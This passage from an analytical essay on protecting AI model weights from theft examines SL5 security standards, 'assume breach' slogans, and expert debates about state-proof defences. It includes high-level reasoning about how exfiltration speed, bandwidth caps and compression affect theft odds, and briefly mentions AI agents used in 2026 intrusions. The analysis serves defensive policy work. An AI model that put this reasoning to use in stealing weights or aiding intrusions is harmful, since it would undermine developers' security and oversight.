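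The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though the acknowledgements don't imply that they endorse all of it. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a researcher who worked on RAND's report, proposes a national programme with the same aim. NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. Its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), published in July as a first draft for comment, sets out the threats to AI data centres and gives only basic recommendations.

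None of this yet covers the servers that the public uses. Thiergart and colleagues designed their network mainly for a company whose models do much of its own research and whose most valuable work happens in-house. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep serving customers at all under SL5. A developer that sells access to its best model has to keep a copy of the weights on machines that handle requests from the public, and the available protections for that copy are the limits, chips and checks described above.

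## Who reads the doctrine as a forecast, and how good is their case?

People often meet "assume breach" alongside slogans that sound like predictions, such as the claims that there are only two types of companies, that a breach is a matter of when rather than if, and that anyone who wants to get in will get in. The speakers who made these lines famous were mostly trying to change how organisations behaved, and we can tell from the advice that followed how far each of them was making a prediction.

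### Where the slogans came from

In August 2011 Dmitri Alperovitch, who ran threat research at the antivirus company McAfee, published a white paper called *Revealed*. Customers had kept asking him whether spies were a problem only for governments and defence contractors. He replied that every sizeable company with valuable trade secrets had already had intruders or soon would, and he divided the world's 2,000 largest companies into "those that know they've been compromised and those that don't yet know".

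Much of his evidence came from a single server that one group of intruders used to control hacked machines. McAfee obtained its logs, which went back to mid-2006, and identified 72 victims, 49 of them in the United States. Thirteen were defence contractors, and the rest included county governments, Olympic committees and the United Nations. The intrusions lasted from under a month to 28 months. According to Alperovitch, the intruders typically emailed someone with the right access, spread to other machines and went for "the key data they came for", so his slogan did come with a claim about the data as well as the break-in.

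The evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence for entry. The published list gives each victim's country and the date and length of the intrusion, but not what the intruders took. The 72 victims, many of which weren't companies, can't show that all of the 2,000 largest companies had intruders. Alperovitch also relied on other investigations, many of them confidential, but organisations usually call in an investigator because they already suspect something. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Dirty, Shady RAT* asked whether McAfee was serving the security community or acting as "circus ringmaster", and reported that the paper led to a public disagreement between two of the largest security firms.

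Eight years later Alperovitch, whom Fortune credits with coining the slogan, revised it. In the magazine's *The Corporate Fortress* (2019) he said that there was now a third type of company, one "able to successfully defend itself against intrusion". By then he had co-founded CrowdStrike, which sells that kind of defence, and the article acknowledged that readers could dismiss the change as a sales pitch. The original slogan is open to the same suspicion, since McAfee also had products to sell in 2011. Still, Alperovitch no longer thinks the slogan covers every company.

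Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, gave the slogan its other common form at a security conference in March 2012. Associated Press' *FBI director* (2012) quotes his two types of companies as "Those that have been hacked, and those that will be." He set no date, so no company could prove him wrong by staying safe. Mueller wanted companies to report attacks, and he promised that the FBI would respect their privacy and try not to disrupt their work. According to eWeek's *FBI Director* (2012), he called cooperation between business and government the key to fighting criminals and spies. A company that expects an attack has a reason to get to know the FBI beforehand, and Mueller needed his audience to accept little more than that.

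Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said in a 2012 interview that "if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in," and told people to accept it. O'Reilly's *Assume breach*, an extract from a security textbook, calls this sentence the core of the doctrine and adds that many people didn't understand what he meant.

Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) reports a talk in which Hayden discussed a formula that calculates risk as threat times weakness times consequence. He said that the field had spent most of its history on weakness and that consequences now mattered most. CRN's *Former CIA Director Says The Private Sector, Not the Government, Will Protect* reports that he told a trade conference that even perfect firewalls, patches and passwords keep out only 80% of hackers. By Bejtlich's argument about repeated attempts, that makes a break-in close to certain at any company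 that attracts attention.

But his advice assumes that an intruder can be inside without having the most valuable data. He told the audience to "Survive while being penetrated" and to protect precious data more heavily than the rest. He also wanted defenders to make intruders take longer to find anything sensitive. In an earlier television interview, PBS NewsHour's *Hayden*, he conceded that probably no defence could keep everyone out but said "we can reduce the chances of damage."

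"Not if, but when" is harder to trace to one person. Microsoft uses it to explain why it pays for detection and response as well as prevention. It says it adopted this strategy after seeing intruders get into many other organisations that had tried to keep them out, not because its own services had been breached. Curt Dukes, a senior NSA official, used the phrase after the OPM thefts. Lyle's *‘Not If, But When’* reports that Dukes went on to recommend offline backups and dividing up networks, which limits what intruders can do "to achieve their mission".

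Some officials have been even more pessimistic about the perimeter. Packet Storm's *Foreign spies 'penetrate' US military networks* describes a hearing at which experts, some from the NSA, told senators to assume that foreign spies were inside the military's networks. They thought the penetration was probably so complete that attempts to curb it should stop. They recommended protecting the data instead of controlling access, so they presumably did not think the data was bound to be lost.

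### Does the phrase make people give up?

Michael Santarcangelo, who writes about security leadership, thinks "assume breach" does harm whatever its speakers intend. In *Security leaders should replace the assumption of a breach*, he argues that executives hear that somebody will break in no matter what they spend, and then ask why they are spending so much. He prefers "anticipate breach". He opens meetings with boards by asking "What happens if a breach happens?", and deliberately says "if" rather than "when".

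Venture in Security's *Learned helplessness is hurting the security industry* makes a similar complaint about the slogans "not if, but when" and "two types of companies". Learned helplessness is a psychologist's term for giving up on a problem after repeated failures, even when a solution is within reach. The article accepts that people who repeat the slogans mean well, but warns that an executive who believes a breach is guaranteed will spend just enough to satisfy the auditors.

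Neither critic offers evidence that companies where people say "assume breach" spend less on security. Microsoft, which uses the phrase often, kept adding security teams and tools, though one rich company isn't much of a test. The critics are more convincing when they argue that people new to the phrase can easily take "assume" to mean "accept".

We can check the executive's reasoning with the formula for the three stages of a theft. Using the same invented numbers as before, suppose an intruder has a 0.3 chance of reaching the asset and then a 0.2 chance of getting it out, and a new internal control would halve the first figure to 0.15. If entry is certain, the control lowers the risk of theft from 6% to 3%. If entry is only 50% likely, it lowers the risk from 3% to 1.5%, so the control is worth twice as much to the company that expects intruders.

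An executive who assumes that attackers will get in should therefore move money towards internal defences, and has no reason to cut the total. Spending on those defences would be a waste if the executive assumed that the theft itself would succeed. The defeatism that Santarcangelo and Venture in Security describe follows from this second assumption, and people fall into it when they take "assume breach" to mean that theft is certain.

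Defenders of the doctrine say that planning for an intruder lets a company contain what would otherwise be a catastrophe. They have in mind cases like the 2011 intrusion at Lockheed Martin, where the intruder logged in but, by the company's account, took nothing important. They also have to explain cases like the theft from OPM. Their claim holds only where somebody has built internal defences and is watching them, and a company can say "assume breach" without doing either.

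### Attackers who move faster than defenders

Containment also takes time, and Dukes doubted that defenders had enough of it even before attackers had capable AI. He said that responding to an intrusion takes hours to days, and that by then an adversary "has already met their objective". He made this pessimistic prediction about the asset while arguing for more spending on prevention, and claimed that spending a tenth of what it cost to clean up after the OPM thefts would have left the government much better prepared.

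A reader who commented on the Venture in Security article went further and blamed the industry's gloom on its reliance on detection and response, which begin only when there is something to detect. The reader thought defenders could now use AI to predict attacks and act before the attacks start. That would help if it worked, but the comment gives no figures for the accuracy of such predictions.

AI also speeds up attackers, and there were two real examples in 2026. At Hugging Face, AI agents reached their target within about two and a half days, even though people were defending the system. Researchers also used Claude to break into OpenAI and move through its systems, but they had permission, so their success doesn't show whether OpenAI would have caught a thief in time.

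Tests on undefended practice networks have a similar limit. They show whether an AI system can find a path to a target and how long it takes. They don't measure the chance that someone would notice and block the path, which is the disputed part of the forecast.

An intruder's speed matters less for stealing model weights than for stealing a password. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance of noticing an intruder on any given day. A human team needs 30 days to reach a 2-terabyte file of weights, and an AI-assisted team needs one day. The table shows the chance that each team finishes copying the file before anyone notices, if nothing else stops them.

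| How the file leaves | Copying takes | 30-day search | One-day search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 4% | 88% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 0.6% | 13% |
| 10 megabits per second, file compressed 16 times | 28 hours | 4% | 80% |

The faster search makes a very large difference in every row. But it can't speed up a transfer through a hardware-capped connection, so the cap in the middle row still cuts the fast team's chance from 88% to 13%. Compression undoes most of the cap's benefit. These figures assume that a fast intruder is no easier to notice on any given day than a slow one. That may overstate the fast intruder's chances, since software that tries hundreds of paths in an afternoon creates more activity to detect.

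People who say that AI-speed attacks weaken detection and response therefore seem right about the search. Whether they are right about weights depends on how tightly the company limits outgoing data, and no developer has published its limit.

### The argument over state-proof security

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and jbash, a pseudonymous commenter who used to work in formal security, have argued online about whether a developer could stop a determined state from stealing its weights. Greenblatt argued that once AI speeds up AI research tenfold, a developer will badly want "state-proof" protection for its weights, roughly RAND's SL5. Soon afterwards, it will want the same protection for its research ideas, and will want to stop outsiders from secretly using its models on the developer's own computers. He thought developers weren't on track and expected them to scramble to catch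 up.

Jbash answered that state-proof security is "not a thing". Greenblatt then gave his definition. If China made stealing the weights one of its three highest-priority cyber operations of the year, the attempt should still fail 80–90% of the time over two years. Jbash didn't think anyone could achieve even 80%, except by never creating the model, and gave several reasons:

- RAND's recommended measures leave out a number of standard spying techniques.
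- Developers will never accept the isolation and the checks on suppliers that SL5 requires. In jbash's experience, organisations ask for a high level of assurance, refuse the only measures that would provide it, and then install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.
- The weights are a file in constant use, which is much harder to protect than one in storage.
- Documents that define security levels tend to measure whether a company enforces its policy, and nobody can be sure of writing a perfect policy.

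Greenblatt's and jbash's positions are closer than they sound. Greenblatt's "state-proof" target still allows a 10–20% chance of theft over two years, or about 5–11% a year. If the same attacker kept trying and the risk stayed the same, the chance of a theft within six years would be 27–49%. Jbash denied that an 80% chance of avoiding theft was achievable but did not say what was, so their claim is consistent with either a 25% or a 95% chance of theft over two years.

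Neither cites an operation or a test that would settle the question, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed in much the same way. Their estimates also apply only to a company that has adopted the strictest measures anyone has proposed, in a year when a leading state makes this theft a top priority. Greenblatt was describing what a developer should aim for, so his 80–90% is not an estimate of the odds that today's defences would hold.

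When asked what would be better, jbash leaned towards preparing for the consequences of a theft, but doubted that companies would do this either, because they would first have to admit that their preventive measures would probably fail. Hayden gave similar advice in 2016. This advice suits an office network better than model weights, because the owner can't undo a theft of weights.

### Brundage and the "security doomers"

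Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote the fullest reply to the pessimists soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, uses that half-joking name for people who think that sophisticated states can't be stopped from stealing AI systems, or that stopping them would slow research so much that it isn't worth trying. He calls this a reasonable position and sets out its grounds:

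- Attackers need to succeed only once and have many possible ways in.
- States spend heavily. The Stuxnet attack, in which malicious software sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost about a billion dollars.
- AI companies depend on so many outside suppliers of hardware, code and data that they struggle even to understand the whole chain. Some employees may be spies, or outsiders may coerce them.
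- Security slows research, and by Brundage's estimate no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest rival. A measure that halved a company's pace would be out of the question.

Stuxnet is good evidence of how far a state will go to get into a protected site. It is weaker evidence that AI model weights will be stolen, because the Stuxnet attackers only had to get a small program in, while someone stealing weights has to get terabytes out past any limits and alarms the owner has set.

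Brundage's own case relies mainly on that size. He would give up on protecting most research ideas and concentrate on weights, because few people need to handle them directly and engineers can limit outgoing data to keep them from being taken. He admits that the engineering isn't trivial but says he has "yet to see an argument as to why it's impossible". He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing the technology, so that stealing a model would cost more than building one.

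He also argues from precedent. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, even though their owners have to keep them ready for use. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, routinely protect private keys that would be worth billions to a thief. These cases show that organisations can protect some valuable assets for decades. But weights in use can't stay locked inside a hardware module as those keys can, and Storm-0558 showed that even keys are not always safe.

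Brundage is optimistic about what is possible, but his view of what companies were doing at the time is nearly as gloomy as that of the people he is answering. He writes that their gradual improvements are "not going to be enough to prevent sophisticated nation-state attackers" from stealing the very powerful systems he expected soon. He adds that the companies admit this, some by saying they aren't there yet and others by not aspiring to stop such attackers. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, which put states that specifically target the company out of scope, fits his description.

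### The pessimists' case without the doctrine

Brundage doesn't list "assume breach" among the pessimists' reasons, and jbash's case doesn't rely on it. People who infer from the doctrine that weights will be stolen seem to do so mostly implicitly. Those who already expect a theft may take the doctrine as confirmation, and those who have heard only the slogans may think they apply to everything a company owns. The link probably comes from the first reason on Brundage's list, that attackers need to succeed only once, which security professionals repeat alongside "not if, but when".

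Venture in Security also objects to that saying, for much the same reason Hutchins and colleagues gave in 2011: an intruder has to get past every stage, and a defender can stop the attempt at any one of them. Over many attempts, though, the intruder needs only one to succeed, so much depends on whether defenders learn from the failed ones.

The slogans add little to an assessment of the risk to weights. Mueller and Hayden were talking about entry, which is already close to certain for a leading AI company. Alperovitch's claim is more relevant, because he said that spies go after every company with valuable secrets and often steal them. That description fits AI companies, but he based the claim on what he had seen intruders do, not on the doctrine.

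The argument from attackers' resources holds up. Some states can spend a billion dollars and several years on one operation, unlike the criminals behind most intrusions, and the weights become more worth stealing as training costs rise. This supports the prediction that someone will try hard to steal them, but not that they will succeed, since the same states have sometimes failed or settled for less than they wanted.

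The gaps that developers admit in their defences are the best reason to expect theft of the weights to succeed, at least in the near term. If a company says it hasn't designed its defences to stop a state that targets it, an observer has no good reason to assume that they would. This evidence bears directly on the two later stages that the doctrine leaves open, reaching the weights and getting them out. But it goes out of date. Anthropic's exclusions apply to one company in May 2025, and they would be weak evidence about a developer that had since moved its best models into isolated enclaves.

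Jbash's point that the weights are in use also holds, and it is most serious for models that a company sells to the public. The argument from AI-assisted attacks partly holds, as the timing figures above suggest. It applies strongly to companies that rely on noticing an intruder during the search, and less to a company that has limited how much data can leave.

Outsiders can partly check the prediction that developers will refuse the necessary measures and call a substitute equivalent, because it is about companies' behaviour. Some developers have accepted controls that must irritate their staff, such as requiring a second person to approve access to weights, and security leaders at two of them contributed to the SL5 draft. None has announced that it has isolated the systems where it develops its most capable models, the measure jbash most doubted they would accept.
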